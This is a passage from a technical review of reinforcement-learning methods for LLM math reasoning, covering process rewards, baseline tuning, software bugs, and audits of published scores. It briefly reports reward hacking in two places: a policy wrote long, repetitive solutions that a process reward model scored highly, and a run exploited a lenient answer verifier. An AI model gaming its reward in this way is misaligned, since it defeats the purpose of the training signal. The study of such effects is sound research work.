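*VinePPO* reports the opposite result for Monte-Carlo values. Every method it compared trained on 64 solutions per problem over eight passes through the data. This total excludes the continuations, but the elapsed time includes them. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster than PPO on RhoMath 1.1B and 1.5 times faster on DeepSeekMath 7B. The design favored PPO in one respect, because VinePPO reused, unchanged, settings that had been extensively tuned for PPO.

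However, the speedup of 3.0 is relative to PPO, which is easier to beat on time than GRPO because it also has to train a value network. *VinePPO* found that this network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps, so PPO used compute on a component that contributed little. The paper also reports that its method is more accurate than GRPO at an equal number of training solutions.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a PRM to choose which solutions to train on. Its method, PROF, samples extra solutions and separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. It keeps the right solutions whose steps the PRM scores highest, and in one version it also keeps the wrong solutions with the lowest step scores. The policy then trains on a balanced selection with the ordinary outcome reward.

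For a comparison at matched cost on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both methods sampled 16 solutions per prompt. GRPO trained on all 16 and PROF on 8. Ye and colleagues calculated the cost as

$$C = C_{\text{inference}} + 3\,C_{\text{training}} + C_{\text{PRM}}$$

If one unit is a pass of one solution through a 7B model, GRPO uses 16 + 3 × 16 = 64 units per prompt. PROF uses 16 + 3 × 8 + 16 = 56, because training on fewer solutions saves more compute than the PRM uses. With equal compute, PROF's average accuracy over five benchmarks was almost 2% higher. This is one of the few comparisons in which a PRM improves results when its own compute is counted. However, Ye and colleagues report no repeats with different seeds, and a difference of this size could come from variation between runs.

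The main results do not compare the methods at equal compute, since PROF sampled eight solutions per prompt and GRPO sampled four. On the same 7B model, PROF scored 51.7% and GRPO 49.9%. AMC 2023, a competition test, accounts for 1.3 points of this 1.8-point lead, and PROF did worse than GRPO on AIME 2024. Adding the PRM's average score to the outcome reward lowered accuracy to 47.3%. The policy had learned to write long, repetitive solutions that the PRM scored highly. Filtering at random was only slightly better than GRPO, which suggests that the PRM's ranking produced most of PROF's gain.

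An *implicit reward* avoids the compute that a separate reward model needs. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* introduces SPRO, which compares the policy's own token probabilities with those of the reference model. It adds up the log-ratios from the start of a solution to the current token, then subtracts the group's average at the same position. This calculation took 0.2 seconds of a 228-second update.

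Starting from the same 7B model and data, SPRO matched GRPO's accuracy with 29% of GRPO's GPU-hours and PRIME's accuracy with 15% of PRIME's. Part of the saving over GRPO came from shorter solutions, which cut the time per update to 84% of GRPO's. These figures imply that SPRO needed about 35% as many updates as GRPO. It needed about 70% as many as PRIME, so most of the saving over PRIME came from using fewer GPU-hours per update. After 432 updates, SPRO averaged 36.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 32.3% for GRPO and 33.4% for PRIME. The paper gives no seed counts. Its headline 12.9% improvement over GRPO is the relative difference between each method's highest score, 38.6% for SPRO and 34.2% for GRPO.

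Singh and colleagues also tested a log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, as a control in their alignment test, and its cosine was −0.01. This doesn't necessarily contradict SPRO's results, because they used the plain ratio. In SPRO's ablation, the plain ratio caused a collapse from 35.6% to 11.4%, and training remained stable only with both the running sum and the comparison at equal positions. It is less clear why SPRO should work at all, since the ratio measures how far training has already changed each token's probability and so contains no new evidence about correctness. The ratio may partly act like a higher learning rate, which an outcome-only arm with a higher rate could test.

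In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) report that training for robot control converged roughly twice as fast with a process reward learned from the robot's own successes and failures.

### Why the results differ

Singh and colleagues point out that their VinePPO-style variant keeps the idea of Monte-Carlo credit assignment but changes much of the original recipe.

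| | VinePPO | VinePPO-style variant |
|---|---|---|
| Start of continuations | Every reasoning step | Five fixed positions |
| Continuations per position | 9 | 4 |
| Solutions per batch | 512 | 64 |
| Length limit | 1,024 tokens | 768 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 | 1 |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | Yes | No |
| Starting model | RhoMath 1.1B or DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on the task | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |

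Cutting at fixed positions can split a calculation and put a good step and a bad one in the same segment. Cutting at every step locates the error more precisely but requires more continuations. The experiments do not show which choice gives more accuracy per GPU-hour.

The amount of data each arm sees may matter more. In Singh and colleagues' first study, outcome-only GRPO went through the 562 training problems more than eight times before using up its token budget, while the Monte-Carlo arm covered about 70% of them once. Early in training, when new problems are plentiful, an extra update that takes little compute helps a lot. In *VinePPO*, every method made eight passes, and the speedup measures how long VinePPO took to match PPO's peak. Once a baseline has stopped improving, more of these updates add nothing, and better credit assignment has more room to help. *VinePPO* also reports higher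 test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which would be an advantage when problems are scarce.

Solution length affects the size of the deficit. With the 380-token limit, 67% of the Monte-Carlo arm's solutions were still too long at the end, compared with 22% for outcome-only GRPO. Raising the limit to 768 tokens cut the deficit at equal tokens from about 14 points to between 6 and 7. These studies did not test much longer solutions, which could favor dense rewards further because a single final grade would have to cover more steps.

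The shared learning rate may also have worsened the Monte-Carlo reward's results. An arm that makes only 50 updates might do better with larger steps, and the gain of 7.7 points from taking four steps per batch supports this. Singh and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each reward, so their largest deficits partly reflect a setting that suited frequent updates that each take little compute.

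PROF and SPRO don't generate continuations, so their successes are easier to reconcile with these results. In PROF's experiments, adding PRM scores to the reward gave poor results, which is consistent with the collapse in Singh and colleagues' PRM pilot. Overall, the evidence is stronger against spending compute on many continuations in short training runs than against dense rewards in general.

The largest remaining gap is in model size, because none of the matched-compute studies goes above 4 billion parameters and their equal-time comparisons of dense rewards all use Qwen2.5-1.5B. The deficit at equal tokens did not shrink between the 0.6B and 4B Qwen3 models, but VinePPO's extra time per update, relative to PPO's, was smaller on the larger of its two models. Running VinePPO's published recipe against a tuned GRPO on a 7B model, with equal GPU-hours and several seeds, would show whether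 its advantage depends on using PPO as the baseline.

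## Experiments that retune or repair the baseline

A new reward can beat a baseline only because the baseline runs at an unsuitable learning rate or contains a programming error. More seeds don't expose such a flaw, since every repeat has it, and neither does matched compute. Researchers can expose it by improving the baseline and measuring how much of the lead remains. (An understated score for the starting model is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

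### Why identical settings can favor one reward

Changing the reward changes the size and noise of the updates, so it also changes the best learning rate. In the previous section's formula for the expected gain from one step, noise increases the penalty for moving too far. Suppose two rewards produce the same average update, but noise makes the mean squared size of the second reward's updates twice as large. Its best step size is then half as large, and so is its gain at that step size. If both arms use the best step size for the less noisy reward, the penalty cancels the noisier reward's entire benefit. Training on the noisier reward then appears to produce no improvement, even though it would produce half as much as the other reward if each arm used its own best step size.

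Adam, the optimizer in Singh and colleagues' experiments, partly solves this problem. It divides each update by its recent typical size, so tripling every credit would hardly change the step. But with a noisier reward, more of each step is still random movement. The noise also changes during training. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticizes fixed schedules for not adjusting to this and proposes a learning rate that depends on the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio.

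These invented accuracies, in percent, show how the winner can change with the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Outcome reward | Dense reward | Dense minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35 | 39 | +4 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 44 | 41 | −3 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 41 | 33 | −8 |

The dense reward scores two points higher than the outcome reward when both arms use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but two points lower when each arm uses its own best rate. An experimenter who tuned the dense reward and left the outcome reward at the lowest rate would report a seven-point gain for the dense reward.

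The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step GRPO runs on GSM8K at three learning rates. At the highest rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy reached 47.8% after 30 steps and then fell to 37.2%. At 10⁻⁵, it ended at 52.6%. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, it ended at 45.4% but was still rising, so the lowest rate might have done best in a longer run.

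### Three ways to choose the settings

The table compares three remedies for an experiment with two arms and four candidate learning rates. The run counts assume ten seeds for each reported result and three for each setting tried during tuning.

| Approach | What it estimates | Runs | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared settings, fixed in advance | The reward's effect at one setting | 20 | Fix a setting already known to suit the new reward |
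| Equal tuning budget for each arm | The gap between the best settings found | 44 | Give the new reward a better range, or report the tuning scores |
| Accuracy across a range | How the gap varies with the setting | 80 | Show only a range in which the new reward does well |

Shared settings are easiest to defend when both arms work best at the same one. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compares its method with GRPO at two learning rates. The method outperformed GRPO at both, and the main comparison uses the lower rate because both methods generally did better there. When the arms work best at different settings, an experimenter can use the baseline's best setting for both. Patterson and colleagues recommend this deliberate handicap because a win despite it gives a lower bound on the improvement. A loss is much less informative,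 since the new reward might have won at its own best setting.

Experimenters who give each method an equal tuning budget must decide what to count, because a dense reward usually has a weight to tune as well as a learning rate. If each method gets the same number of settings, they could try six learning rates in the outcome arm and three learning rates with two weights each in the dense arm.

Tuning also creates the same bias as picking the best seeds, and the bias grows with the number of settings tried. Suppose all settings are equally good, runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each setting gets one run. The best of 12 runs with a new reward would then beat the best of 4 baseline runs by three points on average, even if the reward had no effect. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that the best settings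 can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and recommend separate seeds for the final test.

Fresh seeds remove the bias for the chosen setting, but they can't show whether a different setting would have been better. Patterson and colleagues suggest a resampling method that accounts for this uncertainty. For example, with ten runs per setting, the method resamples the runs within each setting, picks the setting with the best average, and repeats this many times. The spread of the winning averages reflects uncertainty about the choice as well as variation between runs. Patterson and colleagues also advise extending the range of settings whenever the best one lies at its edge.

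Reporting results across a range of settings gives the most information, but only with enough seeds at each setting. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes over each batch, with ten seeds each, and measured how much of the improvement at the best setting remained at the worst. GRPO kept 86% and PPO 54% on a simulated landing task, while GRPO kept 83% and PPO 92% on a task of swinging up a jointed arm. The ten-seed test did not support the finding of an earlier three-seed sweep, which had suggested that the paper's own method was the least sensitive to its settings.

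Sometimes a setting other than the learning rate matters most. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most of the algorithms it tested were sensitive mainly to one to three settings, though these often changed between datasets. Those experiments did not train language models on mathematics, where the important settings may be more stable.

Retuning only the baseline takes less compute. If the new method still does better, poor tuning of the baseline becomes a less likely explanation for its lead.

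### A gain that a faster baseline matched

Singh and colleagues did this in their studies of prompt selection, which vary the choice of training prompts and keep the reward the same in both arms. Before each update, their filter uses a learned critic, like the one in the previous section, to predict the policy's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems. The policy then trains on the six problems with predictions closest to 50% and on two others chosen at random. The filter requires no extra generated tokens, unlike the Monte-Carlo rewards that did worse than the same baseline in the previous section.

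At equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B (95% interval 1.2 to 2.1, 54 seeds) and by 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.4 to 1.1, 60 seeds). At equal training time, the gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 0.5 points, because scoring the candidates takes time. On 1,543 further MATH problems, the gains at equal tokens were 1.1 and 0.8 points. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same pool of training problems. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, had gained 1.0 point over the first six seeds but showed no gain over 18 new ones.

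The filter discards two-thirds of its candidates, so it moves through the training set three times as fast as the baseline, which could have helped by itself. To control for this, Singh and colleagues trained other runs on eight problems drawn at random from the same 24 candidates. These runs scored 1.7 points below the filter on Qwen3-0.6B, and 1.0 and 0.9 points below it in two studies on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scored within 2 points of the baseline on both models, so the gain came from which problems the filter chose.

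The average difficulty of the candidate problems predicted the filter's gains better than the usual explanation, a reduction in tied groups. The filter tended to help when the policy was likely to fail on more than half of the candidates, in which case choosing problems with about a 50% chance of success makes training easier. At the default learning rate, the filter reduced the number of tied groups in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some settings, and not in those with the largest reductions. Five of six preregistered tests agreed with the difficulty rule. In the two most direct tests, Singh and colleagues aimed the filter at problems with a 25% chance of success, and the gain disappeared.

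They then changed the learning rate. The table shows the filter's lead in points. The rows for the default learning rate pool several studies, and each of the other rows comes from 24 seeds.

| Model | Learning rate | Both arms at this rate | Filter at 10⁻⁶, baseline at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10⁻⁶ (default) | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10⁻⁶ (default) | +0.8 | +0.8 |
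| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, falling steadily to 0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, the baseline with the doubled rate did at least as well as the filter. When Singh and colleagues repeated this comparison with a stricter verifier, described below, doubling the rate raised the baseline by 1.9 points (interval 0.5 to 3.3) and left it level with the filter (a difference of 0.03 points, interval ±1.3), using no extra compute.

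On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same doubling of the rate lowered both arms by about three points, and the filter kept its lead. Comparing the filter at the default rate with the baseline at the doubled rate would have shown a gain of 4.0 points, five times the gain when both used the default. Decaying the doubled rate to zero by the end of training avoided this drop. It brought the baseline within half a point of the filter, and the filter's lead under that schedule was close to zero.

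These results suggest that the filter mainly makes the policy learn faster early on. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead peaked at 2.6 points when the runs had used three-sixteenths of their tokens. When 24 pairs of Qwen3-0.6B runs trained for twice the usual budget, the lead fell from 1.9 points at the usual stopping point to 0.5 at the end (interval −0.5 to +1.6). The results don't prove that selecting prompts is useless once the learning rate is right. Singh and colleagues did not tune any of the schedules for the filter, and with both arms at the doubled rate, its estimated lead on Qwen3-0.6B was 0.9 points (interval −0.6 to +2.4).

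### A verifier that accepted unboxed answers

That study of longer training used the stricter verifier because Singh and colleagues' default verifier had given a misleading result. When the default verifier found no boxed answer, it took the last number in the solution. One Qwen3-4B run that stopped boxing its answers ended with 81.4% accuracy under the default verifier and 0.4% under one that required a box.

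Singh and colleagues counted a run as drifting when the two verifiers' scores differed by more than 10 points. In the worst-affected study, this happened in 49 of 408 evaluations. Drift occurred both with and without the filter. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the hardest MATH problems, the filter's lead was 0.2 points under the default verifier but 9.9 under the strict one, because two baseline runs had drifted.

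The repair was to reward only boxed answers. In new runs of the affected configurations, none of 2,196 evaluations showed drift, and accuracy did not fall.

The repair also changed the conclusion about longer training. With the default verifier, the filter's advantage seemed to last, with a lead of 2.1 points at twice the budget over 12 seeds (−0.1 to +4.2). Retraining the same seeds with the strict verifier raised the baseline by 2.3 points and the filter by 0.3, even though the default verifier graded the final answers in both cases. This removed almost the whole lead, so most of it had come from a fault that hurt the baseline more than the filter.

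### Two bugs that weakened a shared baseline

Software errors can affect a whole line of research when many groups copy the same baseline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* studied methods that train on worked solutions from a stronger model and on the policy's own solutions in a single stage. Published papers had reported that these mixed-policy methods beat the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Several of those comparisons used an SFT baseline with two bugs.

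The first bug entered DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, in September 2024. To save memory, a program can split a batch into small pieces, add up their gradients and then update the weights. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, DeepSpeed passed it only the gradients from the first piece. With eight pieces, for example, seven-eighths of the batch would have had no effect on the update.

The second bug was in the training program OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages, instead of averaging over all tokens. If one small batch contains 1,000 solution tokens and another 100, each token in the shorter one counts ten times as much.

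The mixed-policy methods ran on different software, verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the more serious bug lowered the baseline's results but not theirs.

The repair experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three seeds for each version. The table averages accuracy over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The mixed-policy rows use the scores reported in each method's own paper.

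| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT with both bugs | 48.3 |
| SFT, loss bug repaired | 49.1 |
| SFT, optimizer bug repaired | 53.4 |
| SFT, both repaired | 54.0 |
| SFT in verl, as an independent check | 53.8 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 |
| LUFFY | 52.7 |
| Prefix-RFT | 53.8 |
| HPT | 53.8 |
| SRFT | 55.9 |
| SFT in verl, then reinforcement learning | 58.9 |

With the bugs, SFT alone trailed all five mixed-policy methods by 4 to 8 points. After the repairs, it roughly matched or beat four of them. The repaired standard sequence, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, beat all five. It scored 57.0 on six mathematics tests, excluding MMLU-Pro, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five.

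The problem with SRFT's own SFT baseline was poor tuning. It used a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that LUFFY and ReLIFT used. SFT scored 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings. This 5.5-point gain is almost as large as the 5.7 points lost to the two bugs, and it cuts SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

A shortened version of the standard sequence, with 50 reinforcement-learning steps instead of 500, averaged 55.6 on the six mathematics tests. It took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT, so the standard sequence's advantage did not come just from longer training.

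The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where the standard sequence averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests and the best mixed-policy method averaged 21.5. This model's pre-training included less mathematics, and the tracked mixed-policy runs rarely produced correct solutions to learn from. However, the scores for three of the methods came from their own papers, which used a different prompt template.

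The new comparison has weaknesses too. The paper reproduced only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and its LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published result on the mathematics tests. It could not confirm that ReLIFT's and HPT's baselines contained the bugs. SRFT remained ahead on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. The evidence overturns the published comparisons, but mixed-policy training might still add something after a properly trained SFT stage, which none of the original papers tried.

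A second implementation revealed the faults because its loss and gradient sizes did not match those of the first. An experimenter with only one implementation can run a similar check by computing the gradient of the same batch twice, once with the batch whole and once with it split into pieces. The two results should agree up to rounding.

### Why normalization and filtering results conflict

Rewards reach the policy through a training algorithm, and researchers disagree about which parts of the algorithm matter. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with simpler algorithms under the same outcome reward. The simplest, RAFT, trains only on correct solutions. RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for solutions from a slightly older policy. The researchers report tuning every algorithm, including its learning rate and batch size, to its best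 performance. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| REINFORCE without tied groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, although it trained only on correct solutions. It improved faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations as its solutions became less varied, so it would have ranked above GRPO in a shorter experiment.

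To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues added one feature at a time to REINFORCE on the Llama model and compared training rewards. Removing groups with only wrong solutions helped most. Removing groups with only right solutions and dividing by the group's standard deviation each helped little. They conclude that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores groups in which every solution is wrong. Their version of REINFORCE gives each wrong solution a reward of −1, so training on such a group lowers the probability of every solution in it. GRPO gives those solutions an advantage of zero.

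One of their variants, which subtracts the group's mean reward, doesn't fit this explanation. It also gives tied groups zero weight, yet it did not improve on plain REINFORCE. With four solutions per prompt, as in their GRPO runs, it is almost the same algorithm as GRPO, which also divides by the group's standard deviation. Every group that isn't tied has one, two or three right solutions and a standard deviation of either 0.87 or 1, so the division changes the relative weight of groups by at most 15%. Two nearly identical algorithms should not give clearly different results, which suggests that chance or some other difference between the runs affected the ranking.

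The small groups also limit what the experiment can show about dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, the standard deviation is 0.48 when one solution is right and 1 when eight are, so the division roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder problem. It could matter in groups of 16 even if it made no difference in groups of four.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and changed one technique at a time. When they stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch, training became more stable on easy problems and changed little on hard ones. On easy problems, the policy soon gets almost everything right. With rewards of 0 and 1, a batch that is 95% correct has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the division multiplies advantages by 4.6, compared with 2 when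 half the solutions are correct.

Other techniques depended on the starting model or the length limit:

- Averaging the loss over all tokens, instead of first averaging within each solution, helped base models. Models that had already gone through instruction training usually did better with the average per solution.
- Raising the upper clipping limit helped the instruction-trained models. It did little for base models and sometimes hurt them.
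- Ignoring solutions that ran past the length limit helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but made little difference at 20,000.

Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a technique, or about how rewards compare, and both be right about their own setups.

Liu, Liu and colleagues combined two techniques in a method called Lite PPO. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides the result by the batch's standard deviation, and averages the loss over all tokens. On base models it outperformed GRPO and DAPO, a version of GRPO with several added techniques. But their published configuration lists one seed and one learning rate, 10⁻⁶. They attribute part of the benefit of dividing by the batch's standard deviation to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. If they are right, a lower learning rate might have helped GRPO in the same way, and only a comparison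 with a retuned GRPO could show whether Lite PPO adds anything more.

Later work gives this doubt some support. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO (a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation) while training only a small set of added or selected weights. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the three but described the learning rate as decisive for stability. The three methods could still differ in accuracy, and training all the weights may give a different result.

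Later results on filtering also depend on whether the experiment counts the tokens in discarded solutions. DAPO discards tied groups and generates new ones until the batch is full. Singh and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 models and found that it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the same number of tokens, because the discarded solutions used up part of the budget. This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that removing tied groups helps REINFORCE. GRPO already ignores those groups, so replacing them can only help by adding new solutions, and in these runs the new solutions didn't improve accuracy enough to make up for the tokens used by the discarded ones.

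## Audits of published comparisons

Researchers found the bugs and poorly tuned baselines described in the previous section by rerunning other people's comparisons. Audits do this for many published results at once. There appears to be no audit of how many papers on RLVR or process rewards combine several training seeds, matched compute and a tuned baseline. One audit covers some of these practices in 42 papers, and three others re-examine the accuracy scores of well-known models.

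### A count of 42 papers

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for credit assignment, the problem of deciding which tokens, steps or actions deserve credit for an outcome. Zhang checked the full text of 42 papers that propose such methods and recorded what each one reports.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A baseline that credits whole solutions or attempts | 40 |
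| A test of the new credit method with other parts held fixed | 39 |
| A figure for the extra cost of the method | 21 |
| The same model, data and budget for both arms, in full | 19 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Almost all the papers include the right kind of baseline, but only a quarter include repeated training runs. Another seven include repeated runs of the evaluation only. Repeated training is rarer in papers on reasoning (1 of 15) than in papers on agents and multi-agent systems (9 of 27). Zhang suggests that compute costs and the maturity of the tasks may explain the difference.

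The counts don't cover tuned baselines or control rewards, and "the same budget" need not mean the same compute. Still, at most 10 of the 42 papers can meet a standard that requires repeated training, and anywhere from 0 to 10 could also have matched model, data and budget.

The 42 papers are not a random sample, and Zhang warns against applying the counts to the field as a whole. Two researchers independently labeled the papers' methods and agreed on 88.5% of the labels, but that check didn't cover the counts in the table. The current version corrects an earlier one, which made informal claims about all papers and compiled only positive gains. Zhang proposes a checklist for future papers in which a comparison of compute is required but running several seeds is only recommended.

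*Why2Speak* (2026) also states that many recent studies compare rewards using only one training run per reward, though it doesn't count them. In its own experiments, the variation between training runs was larger than the differences between rewards.

### Twenty-one models and their evaluation settings

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compared how the developers of 21 open reasoning models had tested them on AIME 2024. The developers generated between 1 and 64 answers per problem, set length limits between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens, and used at least seven different evaluation programs.

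One audit tested nine of the most widely used models under varied evaluation settings. Changing the temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Changing how many unlikely tokens the model could choose from moved it by up to 8 points, as did running the same test on a different computer cluster. For one model, switching between two evaluation programs changed the score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

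Repeating a test with a new evaluation seed also changed the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation can't be much above 9.1 points when a model answers each of 30 problems once.

They then re-evaluated published models on six mathematics tests with one program and one type of GPU. Each model got ten evaluations on the small tests and three on the larger ones, with its own best temperature and a suitable prompt. These are the results, in percent, for models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

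| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped on MATH-500, where all three models gained at least 12 points. On AIME 2024, LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 10.0 and 7.3 points, but on AIME 2025 they stayed within a point of the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this gap as overfitting to the older test. The gap could also come from leaked problems, or from developers choosing their final model by its AIME 2024 score. A re-evaluation can't distinguish these causes.

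They also conclude that instruction tuning still outperforms most of the RL methods. Their table supports this for MATH-500, but on AIME 2024, LIMR and Oat-Zero both scored at least 12 points higher than the instruction-tuned model.

In their audit, Hochlehnert and colleagues found few reliable gains among models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. The three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests. Only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%, showed gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues considered robust across the tests.

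Their verdict may be too harsh on some models. They illustrate it by comparing each model's average with the range of the starting model's individual evaluations, but an average of ten evaluations is much more precise than a single evaluation. STILL-3 averaged 34.7%, which is 6.0 points above the starting model. Its reported spread implies a standard error of about 2.3 points for that difference, so chance variation in the answers is unlikely to explain it. However, the result covers only 30 problems and one trained model. On the other five tests, STILL-3 was within 2 points of the starting model.

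The audit cannot establish its further conclusion that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better than reinforcement learning. Several of the fine-tuned models learned from solutions written by a much larger model, so their advantage may come from the data. The audit also lists Eurus2 Prime under supervised fine-tuning, although the model's training method, PRIME, is reinforcement learning with a dense reward.

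### Starting scores in seven papers

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. These included a study that trained on a single example, three studies that rewarded the model's own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. For each paper, it compared the model's reported score before reinforcement learning with a score from Qwen's official release or from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

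Chandak and colleagues found that most of the papers had substantially understated the starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better evaluation. They suspect that the low starting scores came from unsuitable prompts, temperatures and length limits, and from grading programs that failed to recognize correct answers. Fixing these problems would raise the score without any training.

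*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting accuracy of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% in the audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The next table shows the gains from the version of the paper that Chandak and colleagues examined, recalculated from the higher starting score.

| Reward for | Reported gain, in points | Accuracy after training | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
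| The correct answer | 28.8 | 78.2% | 13.9 |
| The majority answer | 26.5 | 75.9% | 11.6 |
| A wrong answer | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |

With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards falls by more than two-thirds, and the gain from rewarding boxed answers almost disappears. Random rewards produce 47% of the gain from correct rewards, down from 74%. Correct rewards still beat random rewards by 7.4 points, because both arms start from the same model and its score cancels out. An understated starting score therefore exaggerates the gain from training but doesn't bias a direct comparison between two rewards.

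The recalculated leads mix two evaluation methods, since the trained models have only their original scores. A better evaluation might raise those scores too. If it added 15 points to every model, the reported gains would be correct. The trained models are unlikely to improve that much, because they probably learned in part to cope with the original prompt and format, but only a rerun could measure the increase. The auditors have since agreed that all the models should ideally be re-evaluated in the same way, but to their knowledge, the papers had not released the trained weights.

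A later version of *Spurious Rewards* changed some of the gains but kept the starting score of 49.4%. That score may be accurate for the prompt the paper used. The same model reached 64.4% without training when every answer had to begin by proposing to use Python, and this is almost exactly the score in the other audit. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the improvement on the test counts as better reasoning than about whether the model improved.

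### Fourteen scores from seven published models

If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight. A comparison that gives the trained model eight attempts and the starting model one could therefore show a 63-point gain even if training changed nothing. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that unequal sampling budgets of this kind inflate many reported gains.

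One audit reran seven published models with 32 answers per problem, the same answer checker and similar prompts, and compared the results with 14 published scores. Eight of the published scores were higher than the rerun scores, and six were lower. The largest difference was 15.8 points, for Open-RS3 on AIME 2024.

The differences were concentrated in AIME 2024, where six of the seven published scores were higher than the rerun and the average difference was 5.2 points. The seven scores on other tests were on average 0.8 points lower than the rerun. We would expect this pattern if developers chose their best model or settings by AIME 2024 score, but seven scores are too few to establish that they did.

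Three of the models also appear in the audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The table gives their AIME 2024 accuracy in percent.

| Model | Published | Rerun by Tu and colleagues | Rerun by Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

The two reruns differ by 1 to 3 points, and both are below the published score for every model. Their agreement makes it unlikely that either audit's settings were bad for these models. All three models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7% in the second audit. Relative to that score, Open-RS3's gain falls from 18.0 points with its published score to 1.0 with the rerun, and DeepScaleR's falls from 14.4 to 8.3.

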